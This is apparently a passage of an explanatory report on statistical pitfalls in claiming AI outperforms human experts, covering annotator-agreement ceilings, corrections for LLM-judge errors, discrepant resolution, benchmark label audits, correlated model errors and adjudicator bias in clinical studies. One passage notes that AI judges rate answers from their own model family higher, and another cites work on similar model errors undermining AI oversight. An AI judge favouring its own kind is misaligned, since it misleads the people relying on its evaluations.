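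The ceiling is calculated from how often annotators agree. Two annotators agree whenever both are right, and they may also agree when both are wrong. Xu and colleagues assume that an annotator is no less likely to be right when another is right, so both are right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. Average accuracy can therefore be no higher than roughly the square root of the average agreement rate. If annotators agree on 81% of cases, for example, they are right at most about 90% of the time. A study with only one expert can't use this method because it has no agreement to measure.

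The floor is the rate at which the model matches the combined human labels, usually a majority vote. It is valid only if, when the human label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. On a yes/no question, this means the model must correct at least as many human errors (b) as it repeats (d).

Xu and colleagues tested both assumptions on their generated pictures. When one annotator was right, another's accuracy was slightly higher than usual, at 85.0% instead of 83.6% for colours and 58.6% instead of 54.2% for shapes. When the combined human label was wrong about the shape, the weaker of two models was right 57.9% of the time and the stronger one 89.5%. Both models were always right when the human label was wrong about the colour.

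These conditions favour the second assumption. The models had learned to detect and count objects in generated pictures, so they were unlikely to copy people's counting mistakes. A language model trained on human labels is much more likely to repeat the mistakes in them.

The method can certify a model as superhuman when it is no better than people. The experts who predicted the results of A/B tests were right only about half of the time, even by majority vote. A model that always reproduced the majority vote would match every label, while the ceiling for the experts would be lower because they sometimes disagreed with one another. With enough cases, the method would therefore certify the model as superhuman, although its predictions would be right only about half of the time.

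Xu and colleagues applied the method to models from 2020 and earlier on real benchmarks. In one benchmark, SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model SemBERT matched the human labels 91.9% of the time, above a ceiling of 90.4% for the average annotator. Xu and colleagues calculated a confidence of 99.99% that it was superhuman. That figure accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for the possibility that either assumption is false. On a test with five grades of sentiment, the best model matched 59.1% of the labels, well below the ceiling, so they could not certify it as superhuman.

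Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true answers, where possible, to test the assumptions. The same answers can also provide a direct estimate of the model's accuracy.

### Correcting the scores that AI judges give

Developers often use a language model to grade far more answers than people could. Recent work on correcting these grades combines them with a small set of human labels, which it treats as correct.

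The Rogan-Gladen formula is one way to correct raw scores for a judge's errors. Suppose an AI judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, as in an example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. A model that is right 60% of the time then gets a raw score of 66%, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 84%. The judge's errors raise the weaker model's score, lower the stronger one's and shrink the gap from 30 points to 18. If the investigators know the judge's error rates, they can use the formula to recover the true rates of 60% and 90%.

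Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average score on all the answers and subtracts the average amount by which the judge overrated a random sample that people also labelled. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen formula, it doesn't need separate estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The audit of agreed cases follows the same logic. Treating every agreed answer as right gives the AI 94.0%, and the errors in the random sample show that this is 5.1 points too high.

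A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge's scores get, relying mostly on the human labels if the judge is poor. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen formula in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be for yes/no verdicts. The next table applies their formulas to the judge just described, assuming that the model's true accuracy is 80%, people have labelled 200 randomly chosen answers, and the judge has graded an unlimited number of others.

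| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels only, ignoring the judge | 2.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 4.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.6 points |
| PPI++ | 2.3 points |

The investigators would have got a better estimate by ignoring the judge than by using the Rogan-Gladen formula, which would need about three times as many human labels to match the precision of PPI++.

One advantage of the Rogan-Gladen formula, shown in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, is that it stays accurate when the labelled answers come from an easier or harder set than the rest, provided that the judge's error rates don't change. Suppose people labelled answers from a set where the model was right half of the time, and the judge scored that set at 60%. Prediction-powered inference would then subtract 10 points from the judge's score on the main set. If that score is 78% and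 the true accuracy is 80%, prediction-powered inference would report 68%, while the Rogan-Gladen formula would report 80%.

However, a judge's error rates often change, especially between the models it grades. Fiedler measures a judge's quality with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by J, so it magnifies small mistakes in the estimated error rates when the judge is poor.

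Fiedler had the language model Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions by two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
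| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting the raw result by assuming the same error rates for both models made it much worse, and the true value was well outside the resulting interval. Using separate error rates avoided this false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead. Fiedler concludes that researchers with a judge this poor should doubt every estimate and report J separately for each model, with its confidence interval. To compare an AI with an expert, investigators would need to test the adjudicator separately on each side's answers, even if the same person or model judges both.

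## How many errors hide where the AI and the label agree

Defenders and critics of discrepant resolution can accept the same formulas and still disagree about whether to use it, because they expect different numbers of shared errors. With a perfect adjudicator, resolution improves the AI's score only if the share of cases in which the AI corrects the expert or the existing label (b) is more than twice the share in which it repeats the mistake (d).

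This follows from the two biases described earlier, which are d − b when investigators mark the AI against the label and d after resolution. The second is smaller in size only if

d < |d − b|.

If d is at least as large as b, the right-hand side is d − b, which can't be larger than d, so resolution doesn't help. If b is larger than d, the condition becomes d < b − d, which simplifies to b > 2d.

The label is wrong in b + d of all cases, so b > 2d means the AI corrects more than two-thirds of the label's errors. In the 1,000-case example, it corrects 64%.

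If the AI's errors were independent of the label's, the AI would be as accurate on mislabelled cases as on the rest. It would then meet the condition whenever it was right more than two-thirds of the time, which is a low bar for a system being compared with experts. A critic can reply that people tend to mislabel misleading cases, which may mislead the AI too.

The adjudicator's verdicts show how many labels were wrong among the disagreements (b), but not how many errors the AI and the label share (d). Investigators can still calculate how many shared errors would cancel the benefit of resolving disagreements. That number is half of b, and they can then consider whether that many shared errors are likely.

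### Relabelled examples in four datasets

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, took 160 examples from each of four datasets that test whether one text is factually consistent with another. An ensemble of GPT-4 and PaLM2 labelled every example. The researchers kept the original label where the ensemble agreed with it. Where it disagreed, two of them relabelled the example without seeing either earlier answer, then discussed their differences. The two agreed on 75.7% of examples before the discussion and 93.2% after.

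The first two columns of figures below come from the researchers. The third is half the number of wrong labels, and the last is the number of shared errors expected if the ensemble was as accurate on mislabelled examples as on the others. Both calculations assume that the researchers' new labels are right.

| Dataset | Ensemble disagreed with label | Label was wrong | Shared errors that cancel the benefit | Expected if errors are independent |
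|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 13.5 of 97 agreed (13.9%) | 11 |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 17 of 105 (16.2%) | 7 |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 6.5 of 132 (4.9%) | 1 or 2 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 5 of 124 (4.0%) | 2 |

In PAWS, the ensemble matched 124 of the 160 original labels (77.5%) and 134 of the revised ones (83.8%). If five of the 124 agreed labels are wrong, the ensemble's true accuracy is 129 out of 160, halfway between the two scores. If more than five are wrong, the original score is the better estimate. If more than ten are wrong, the true accuracy is below the original score, so the revision moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

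If errors were independent, resolving disagreements would help in all four datasets, though only barely in MNBM. But the models and the original annotators could plausibly make the same mistakes. When the two researchers settled their differences, 69.3% of the changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one had spotted an inconsistency that the other had overlooked. If the models and the original annotators overlook the same small inconsistencies, both will label the example consistent, and nobody will check it again. A random check of the agreed examples would show how often this happens, and labelling all 458 would have taken only about two and a half times the work of labelling the disagreements.

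Nahum and colleagues then scored nine models against both sets of labels. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.83, while that of DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on the datasets' own labels, fell from 0.76 to 0.73. These changes imply that GPT-4 had answered correctly on roughly 74 of the 84 examples with wrong labels, while DeBERTa had answered correctly on about 32 and repeated the wrong label on about 52. DeBERTa had probably learned the annotators' habits. It called only 36% of the examples whose labels changed consistent, when 58% really were. Among examples whose labels stayed the same, it called a similar share, 35%, consistent.

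DeBERTa's fall is good evidence that a model can repeat more label errors than it corrects, but comparing it with GPT-4 isn't quite fair, because GPT-4 helped to choose which labels the researchers reviewed and DeBERTa did not. Suppose 20 of the agreed labels are wrong, and GPT-4 repeated all 20 while DeBERTa repeated 12 and was right on 8. Correcting those labels would lower GPT-4's score by 20 examples but DeBERTa's by only 4, so GPT-4's lead would shrink from 64 examples to 48. It would take far more hidden errors than that to reverse the order of these two models. A third model, which had extra training on similar tasks, stayed at 0.87 under both sets of labels and was still the most accurate of the nine.

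A second experiment avoids the problem by using SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries. Three experts had already rated every summary, whether or not a model's rating differed from the crowd workers' earlier one. The language models' ratings correlated with the experts' much better than the crowd workers' did. The evidence that models label better than ordinary crowd workers is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular accuracy figure.

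### Benchmarks cleaned by starting from the models' mistakes

Comparing labels with the answers of more models leaves fewer wrong labels unnoticed, because a wrong label stays hidden only if every model matches it. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* to build "platinum benchmarks", on which a perfect model could score 100%. They gave questions from 15 older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong according to the answer key. They corrected errors in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise flawed.

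They removed 662 of the 3,662 questions, including 352 of the 600 in a benchmark of questions about images. They corrected the answer key for 26 questions in the other 14 benchmarks. The table shows five of the 15 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Removed | Key corrected | Models' errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
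| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| TabFact (reading tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 | 75% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 250 | 86 | 4 | 82% |

Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that these counts are a lower bound, since their method misses any flawed question on which every model's answer matches the key. For example, it would miss an ambiguous question if all the models answered it in the sense its writer intended.

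This matters less for their conclusion than it would for a claim of superhuman performance. They argue that leading models still fail at simple tasks, and they checked by hand every failure they report. Wrong answers that match a wrong key would be further failures, so finding them would only strengthen the argument. Hidden errors would, however, weaken Nahum and colleagues' argument that models are better than their scores suggest.

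Researchers often report how many of the questions they flag turn out to be flawed, which doesn't show how many flawed questions they missed. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), for example, describes a method that directs experts to suspicious questions in nine benchmarks, and up to 84% of the questions it selects are flawed. That makes it an efficient way to find flawed questions, but it could reach 84% whether it found nearly all of them or only half.

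In OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, an automated pipeline that examined models' attempts and failures flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken. Human annotators identified 249, so the pipeline missed at least 49 of the tasks they considered broken.

Models had also passed many of the broken tasks. The best pass rate was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, which leaves 144 failures. Even if all 144 were on broken tasks, that model must have passed at least 105 of the 249. Its solutions to those tasks may have been good, but anyone who reviewed only its failures would not have seen them.

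### GPQA's questions and its experts

The same arithmetic applies to GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark. According to the benchmark tracker labindex, the research group Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset, may be invalid, which is about 16 questions. The highest score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is 96.3%, by GPT-6 Astra, which missed about seven questions. If the estimate is right, the model matched the answer key on about nine or more invalid questions, through luck, memorization or the same misreading as the question's writer.

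According to Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, a 2026 audit of GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro found that up to 12% of the questions had formatting errors, wrong keys or several valid answers, and the best models scored around 98% on the cleaned versions. The summary leaves out how the auditor chose which questions to inspect. The 98% is a fair estimate of the models' accuracy if the auditor checked every question, but it may be too high if the auditor started with questions on which strong models contradicted the key, because nobody would have looked for wrong keys that the models matched.

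Researchers have also raised the human score on GPQA from 65% to 74% by discounting clear mistakes that the experts recognized afterwards. This is reasonable, since a slip or a misread question is weak evidence of what an expert knows. But the revision is one-sided, like discrepant resolution. It excuses some of the experts' wrong answers without looking for right answers that were lucky guesses, so the score can only rise.

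A model that misread a question gets no such allowance. The 65% figure is the experts' accuracy under test conditions, and 74% is closer to what they could do if they checked their work. For the Diamond subset, labindex gives an expert accuracy of 81.3%, while Artificial Analysis uses 65%. The best models now score above all three figures, but a model that scored 70% would have been above the experts if their accuracy was taken as 65%, and below them on either of the other figures.

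### Checking questions that no model disputes

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) chose questions without considering the models' answers. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. Fourteen experts reviewed 100 random questions from each subject, 5,700 in total, and looked up the original source where they could find it. The resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux, gives an estimate of the errors in the whole benchmark, not just a lower bound.

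"Are We Done with MMLU?" estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are flawed. Only 1.42% of all questions have a wrong key. Another 2.47% are unclear, 1.54% have more than one correct answer, 0.62% have none, and 0.44% have badly presented options. The flaws are spread very unevenly across subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions reviewed were flawed and 33 had the wrong key, while in nine subjects, including philosophy and medical genetics, the reviewers found no flaws.

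Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on all the virology questions and 91% on the sound ones, which implies that it matched the key on about 21 of the 57 flawed questions. A reviewer who checked only the questions where the model disagreed with the key would have missed those 21 and found the other 36, or 63%.

In professional law and formal logic, models sometimes matched the key at least as often on flawed questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorized the answers during training, which would produce shared errors that resolving disagreements cannot detect. But most of the flawed questions in these two subjects (11 of 18 in law and 9 of 13 in logic) had several correct answers, so a model could match the key without making a mistake.

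In high-school mathematics, both ways of searching found errors in about 1% of questions, though the comparison is small. Gema and colleagues found one flawed question, with a wrong key, in a random sample of 100. Vendrow and colleagues, who started from the models' mistakes, removed two of the full set of 270 questions and corrected no keys. Their approach doesn't seem to have missed much here, and the choice of method may hardly matter in subjects with clear answers and few bad questions.

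Asking a model directly to find flawed questions did not work well either. Without reference material, the best of four models found just under half of the flawed questions in MMLU-Redux. With passages from a search engine, one model found 84% of them, but it also flagged many sound questions. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

### How similar models' mistakes are

To judge whether two parties share more errors than chance would produce, researchers need to allow for their accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure, error consistency. Let o be the share of cases on which both parties are right or both are wrong, and let m and p be their accuracies.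 If their errors were independent, that share would be

e = mp + (1 − m)(1 − p).

Error consistency is then

k = (o − e)/(1 − e),

which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the two are always wrong on the same cases. In the 1,000-case example, o is 0.85 and e is 0.779, so k is 0.32.

The condition b > 2d sets a limit on k that depends on the AI's accuracy. If the label is right 90% of the time, k must be below 0.26 for resolution to improve the score of an AI that is also right 90% of the time. The limit is about 0.40 for an AI that is right 95% of the time and 0.10 for one that is right 80%. A good AI can therefore share a fair number of errors with the label before resolution does harm.

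Goel and colleagues extend the measure, in a version they call CAPA, to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability that a model gives each option. By this measure, models' mistakes have become more similar as their capabilities have increased.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among another 349 models answering 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13%. An adjudicator who sees only disagreements would therefore miss about two to three times as many of these double errors as if the models had picked wrong answers at random.

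Models from the same company or with the same architecture resembled each other more than average, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

They also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Models less accurate than that model scored too high, because they repeated many of its errors and corrected few, while more accurate models scored too low. These two outcomes correspond to the two signs d − b can take.

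*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) seems to find the opposite, but the disagreement rates it reports are lower than they would be if the models' errors were independent. Among models with an accuracy above 60%, pairs gave different answers on 16% to 38% of MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 32% of GPQA questions. With independent errors, two models that are each right 70% of the time would disagree on about half of the questions. The reported rates are still substantial, and matter to anyone who swaps one model for another.

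Agreement among models can also mean that the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 models in the study got wrong according to the key. All 37 models gave the same answer on one question, and 36 gave the same answer on each of six others. Some of this agreement occurred because the test was flawed and the models were right. Researchers can't tell whether the models or the key is wrong without checking the questions.

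### Whether models and experts make the same mistakes

The number of hidden errors depends on how often AI models and people make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured these shared errors much less often than errors that models share with each other. The dermatologists described earlier did badly on the images that AI models misclassified, which suggests that people and models share many errors. Better estimates come from studies with known answers that report how often the AI and the experts were both wrong on the same case.

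*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares language models with committees of three people on questions about AI safety. The committees were right 62.5% of the time and the main model 65.3%. Human and model errors were far from independent, with a correlation of 0.41, though this was lower than the 0.60 between two models, Sonnet and Gemini. Error correlation is nearly the same as k when the two sides are about equally accurate.

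A committee and a model were both wrong on about 21% of questions, since at least one of them was right on 78% to 79%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13%.

Errors can also be almost independent. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), two fine-tuned models working together and a majority of 48 experts judged 89 pitches for management research. Both sides were right on 24, only the models on 32, only the experts on 13, and neither on 20. If their errors had been independent, both sides would have been wrong on about 19.

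The next table compares these two studies with the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*. For those datasets, it uses the rough shares calculated earlier for the AI and the first person to answer.

| Comparison | Only the AI right | Both wrong | Human errors that the AI corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten datasets, one person | 21% | 10% | 68% |
| Research pitches, expert majority | 36% | 22% | 62% |
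| AI safety questions, committee of three | 16% | 21% | 43% |

If two wrong answers always match, the AI must correct more than 67% of the label's errors to meet the condition. Only the ten datasets meet it, and only narrowly. The models fail on the research pitches because they are right only 63% of the time, even though they share hardly any extra errors with the experts. If the two sides gave different wrong answers on at least five of the 20 pitches that both misjudged, an adjudicator would see those cases and resolution would help.

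Both sides made many mistakes on these hard tasks, so the results are probably weak evidence about copying numbers from a trial report. An AI that is right 95% of the time has much more room for shared errors. The figures do show that investigators cannot assume that errors are independent, or that independence is enough.

Telling a model to think differently from people does not reliably reduce the overlap between its errors and theirs. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found positive correlations between human and model errors in forecasting, strong on the benchmark ForecastBench and weaker in predictions about social-science studies. It tested prompts with instructions to anticipate and correct human errors, to argue against the human reasoning, or to rely on different information. The correlation stayed positive in every case except one, in which a model reasoned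 against the consensus about the social-science studies.

Because the overlap varies so much between tasks, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that each hospital or clinic measure it on its own cases before using a language model to check its clinicians' work. The paper argues that a second check reduces errors only to the extent that it makes different errors from the first. This measurement would also give researchers an estimate of d for the cases and clinicians they are studying.

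## Whether the adjudicator is impartial between the AI and the expert

On yes/no questions, a biased adjudicator can make the less accurate side look more accurate, which errors shared by the AI and the expert can't do. Defenders of discrepant resolution therefore also need the adjudicator to wrongly reject similar shares of the AI's correct answers (e1) and the expert's correct answers (e2).

### Why an adjudicator might lean to one side

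An adjudicator who knows which answer came from the AI may trust it too much or too little. A reviewer employed by the company that makes the AI has a reason to favour it, and a senior doctor may hesitate to side with an AI over a colleague.

The AI's explanation can also sway the adjudicator. A language model can argue fluently for its answer, while a hospital database may record the expert's answer only as a code. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which wrong suggestions from an AI roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists reading mammograms. If a wrong suggestion misleads an adjudicator in the same way, the adjudicator rules against an expert who was right, which raises e2. People who judge debates between AI systems face the same risk.

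Hiding names and explanations doesn't help if the adjudicator makes the same mistakes as one side. A radiologist who trained with the expert may misread the same kind of shadow, which raises e1. An AI judge trained on much the same text as the AI may make the same errors, which raises e2. AI judges also tend to rate longer answers and answers from their own family of models higher. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, replacing an expert panel with an AI judge changed the preferred text in 41.7% of pairwise comparisons.

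When a question has no single right answer, the adjudicator can pick the winner by taste. Suppose an AI and an expert disagree on 150 cases. Each is the only one right in 55, and both answers are defensible in the other 40. If the adjudicator prefers the AI's style in 30 of those 40, the AI wins 85 to 65 although neither side is more accurate.

### Win rates in the stroke records

In the stroke study by Zhong and colleagues, a panel settled 20 randomly chosen disagreements between hospital staff and a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, on each of eight items. The items came from 2,416 reports of procedures to remove clots from brain arteries. The researchers call the share of these 20 cases decided in each side's favor its "accuracy", but it is a win rate.

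They also report how often the model matched the staff. Multiplying the gap between the two sides' shares by the disagreement rate gives the lead across all the reports. The table shows this lead for seven of the eight items.

| Item | Model right | Staff right | Reports with a disagreement | Model's lead over all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug given | 20 | 0 | 4.5% | 4.5 points |
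| Stroke severity on admission | 19 | 1 | 12.7% | 11.4 points |
| Blood flow after the procedure | 18 | 1 | 8.5% | 7.2 points |
| Stent in the neck artery | 16 | 4 | 0.9% | 0.5 points |
| Balloon widening of the neck artery | 14 | 6 | under 6% | under 2.4 points |
| Stent in a brain artery | 10 | 10 | under 6% | 0 points |
| Balloon widening of a brain artery | 1 | 19 | under 6% | staff lead by under 5.4 points |

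For the clot-dissolving drug, the model won 100% of its disagreements with the staff. The two gave the same answer in 95.5% of the reports, so the model's lead in accuracy is at most about 4.5 percentage points. Its 95% win rate on stroke severity gives it a lead more than twice as large, because the two sides disagreed far more often.

Twenty cases is also a small sample. For 20 wins out of 20, an exact 95% interval for the true win rate runs from 83% to 100%, which puts the lead between 3.0 and 4.5 points. For 14 out of 20, it runs from 46% to 88%, so the model may not be ahead. The paper's claim that the model outperformed the staff on seven of the eight items includes the 14-out-of-20 result and the 10–10 tie.

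The neck stent is an exception. The model and the staff disagreed on only about 21 reports (0.9%), so the panel saw nearly all of the disagreements. The model was right in 12 more of these cases than the staff were, out of nearly 2,400 reports.

The panel consisted of two senior stroke physicians and four medical students. Each physician's vote counted 0.7, and the students' votes counted 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, depending on their year. Together, the physicians outweighed the students 1.4 to 0.8, so they decided every case on which the two physicians agreed. Each physician matched the panel's consensus at least 95% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they were right, since their own votes largely determined the consensus.

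One important safeguard was that the panel members read each report and answered the question themselves, independently of one another, so the model could not persuade them with an explanation. But like the model, they judged each case from the report alone, whereas the staff had also used hospital tables, which often contained details missing from the reports.

In a sample output, the model answers "no" to the question about a neck stent because the report doesn't mention one. If only the table recorded a stent in another case, the staff would correctly enter "yes", but the model would answer "no" and the panel probably would too, so the staff would be marked wrong. This raises e2, and the missing tables seem unlikely to raise e1 as much.

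The panel favored the model 16 to 4, but the two sides could still be equally accurate if the panel wrongly rejected 60% of the staff's correct answers and none of the model's. That would be very surprising if everyone had the same information, but less so if the staff's correct answers often came from a table the panel never saw.

The panel also answered questions with the same wording and options as the model's instructions. For stroke severity, the instructions specify the score before any treatment. If some staff had entered a later score, the panel would have ruled against them because they had answered a slightly different question.

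However, the panel sided with the staff in 19 of 20 disputes about balloon widening in the brain, so it did not simply favour the model. Doctors describe that procedure in many different ways, which Zhong and colleagues suggest may have led the model to make mistakes. Any bias in the panel probably varied from item to item.

Zhong and colleagues caution that the sample of disagreements was small and may not represent all the reports. They also compared models only on reports for which Llama had produced a valid answer, which they acknowledge may have fitted the test to Llama's behaviour. All the reports came from one health system. The staff were trained for the task but had no formal clinical training, so outperforming them does not show that a model outperforms experts.

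### otto-SR and the human reviewers

The reported gap is larger for otto-SR, the system for systematic reviews, which scored 93.1% on data extraction against 79.7% for graduate-level researchers. The test covered 4,495 data points from 495 studies. According to the abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the reference standard came from "blinded adjudication" of the data that the original reviews' authors had extracted. The abstract does not specify which data points the adjudicators checked or what they were blinded to.

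If the adjudicators checked only the items on which otto-SR or the researchers contradicted the original review, they would miss errors that all three made. Those errors would raise otto-SR's and the researchers' scores equally and leave the 13.4-point gap unchanged.

Bias would have to be severe to explain the whole gap. The researchers' answers counted as wrong on 20.3% of the items. If otto-SR's score is right and the researchers were equally accurate, the adjudicators must have wrongly rejected about two-thirds of those answers. Good blinding makes that unlikely, but a scoring rule could still favor one side, for example by counting a correct but less detailed entry as an error.

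The screening results don't depend on an adjudicator, because otto-SR and the human researchers were both scored against the original reviews' final decision on each article. otto-SR found 96.7% of the studies the reviews had included, and the human researchers found 81.7%, with almost the same specificity. If otto-SR corrected a mistake in the original decisions, the correction counted as an error. The screening results are better evidence than the extraction scores that otto-SR outperforms the researchers, although they show only how well each reproduced earlier human decisions.

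Cochrane publishes reviews of medical evidence. For 12 of these reviews, otto-SR also found 114 eligible studies, while the original authors had found 64. Two people reviewed every discrepancy, so most of the additional studies probably meet the criteria. But these two people could have found out whether the original authors had included a study, because Cochrane's reviews are public.

otto-SR was also updating the reviews, so some of the additional studies may have appeared after the original authors finished searching. Such a study shows that a review is out of date, not that its authors overlooked something. Neither count includes eligible studies that both sides missed. The numbers 114 and 64 therefore don't measure accuracy, although *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* cited them in support of "superhuman performance" at a conference in May 2026.

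### Doctronic and the urgent-care clinicians

Doctronic is a company whose AI system interviews patients by text chat, lists at least four possible diagnoses and drafts a treatment plan. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared the system with clinicians on 500 consecutive urgent-care video visits. A GPT-4 model compared the notes and found that the main diagnoses matched in 405 visits. One physician then reviewed 97 mismatches, although 405 matches should leave only 95.

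| Physician's verdict | Visits |
|---|---|
| AI's note better | 35 |
| Clinician's note better | 9 |
| Same diagnosis after all | 36 |
| Impossible to decide | 17 |

The physician judged the AI right in 35 of the 44 decided cases (80%), giving it a lead of 26 visits out of 500, or 5.2 points. McNemar's statistic is 15.4, so luck is a poor explanation for the lead. The 17 undecided cases matter more. If the clinicians were right in all of them, the lead would fall to 1.8 points, which could easily be luck. If the AI was, the lead would rise to 8.6 points.

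The GPT-4 judge was wrong about 36 of the 97 mismatches, often because the clinician had written a vaguer diagnosis, such as "viral infection" instead of "viral pharyngitis". It may also have matched diagnoses that were different. People checked some random pairs of notes when the researchers developed the judge's instructions, but the physician's review covered only the mismatches.

That physician knew which notes came from the AI. Hayat and colleagues write that blinding "proved impractical" because the AI's notes were so uniform that a reader recognized them after a few pairs. All the authors own shares in Doctronic. If the two sides were equally good in the 44 decided cases, the physician must have wrongly rejected about 59% of the clinicians' correct answers and none of the AI's.

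The physician was often judging the quality of a note rather than a factual question, for which 59% would be implausible. The physician preferred the AI's notes for showing more appropriate reasoning or following guidelines more closely. In one example, a woman had pain in her side soon after treatment for a urinary infection. The AI suggested kidney stones and ordered tests and scans. The clinician wrote "flank pain", recommended ibuprofen and told her which symptoms to watch for. The physician preferred the AI's note. Its plan may have been safer, but the study did not follow up to find out whether she had a kidney stone.

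In another example, a woman had a sore throat, and the AI's main diagnosis was a viral infection. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just tested positive for strep throat, noted swollen tonsils and diagnosed strep. The physician rated neither note superior. The daughter's illness isn't in the AI's note, so the AI apparently lacked that evidence.

The clinicians' notes were also shorter because each clinician received the AI's note before the visit. In the examples, they wrote "See intake" instead of repeating the patient's history. A reviewer who rewards thorough notes would penalize them for this, though it has nothing to do with skill.

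Showing clinicians the AI's note first also changes which cases become disagreements. If a clinician who would have been right alone follows the AI into an error, the case counts as an agreement and the error goes unseen, when it would otherwise have been a disagreement that the AI lost. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have anchored on the AI's note, and state that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy". Doctronic's *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians* nevertheless presents the study as proof of "accuracy matching that of experienced human physicians".

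### How often expert adjudicators agree

If two qualified adjudicators would reach different verdicts, a study's result depends partly on which one the investigators chose. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI flagged possible departures from clinical guidelines. Three academic urologists read the same transcripts and applied the same guidelines, but their agreement on which flags were meaningful was only slight to fair, so the AI's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's judgment served as the reference.

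*Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026), which shares its lead authors with the audit, warns of a further risk, that reviewers who see automated flags may anchor on the machine's interpretation. They could then agree with one another more often without being right more often.

Disagreement was even greater in mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with mental-health problems. The psychiatrists had similar training and used the same rubric, but their intraclass correlations ranged from only 0.087 to 0.295. On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement and values below 0.40 are usually considered poor.

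The psychiatrists' ratings differed consistently, so the differences would not tend to average out as random mistakes would. The gaps between raters reached 1.69 points on a five-point scale and were largest for suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings by different priorities: safety, keeping the person engaged, and cultural context. If an AI gave someone in crisis mainly a hotline number and a therapist mainly kept the conversation going, which response was rated higher could depend on which psychiatrist rated them.

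Experts agree more on questions with clearer evidence, but disputed cases are still hard. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) compared an AI with pathologists who graded cancer in tissue samples. The pathologists' agreement on 347 randomly chosen samples was between 0.90 and 0.94, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes large differences more. Agreement was between 0.57 and 0.67 on 548 cancerous samples from another group of patients, where two pathologists had disagreed and a third had adjudicated. Lower agreement was inevitable because the study selected these samples for disagreement, but investigators who send only disputes to an adjudicator make the same selection.

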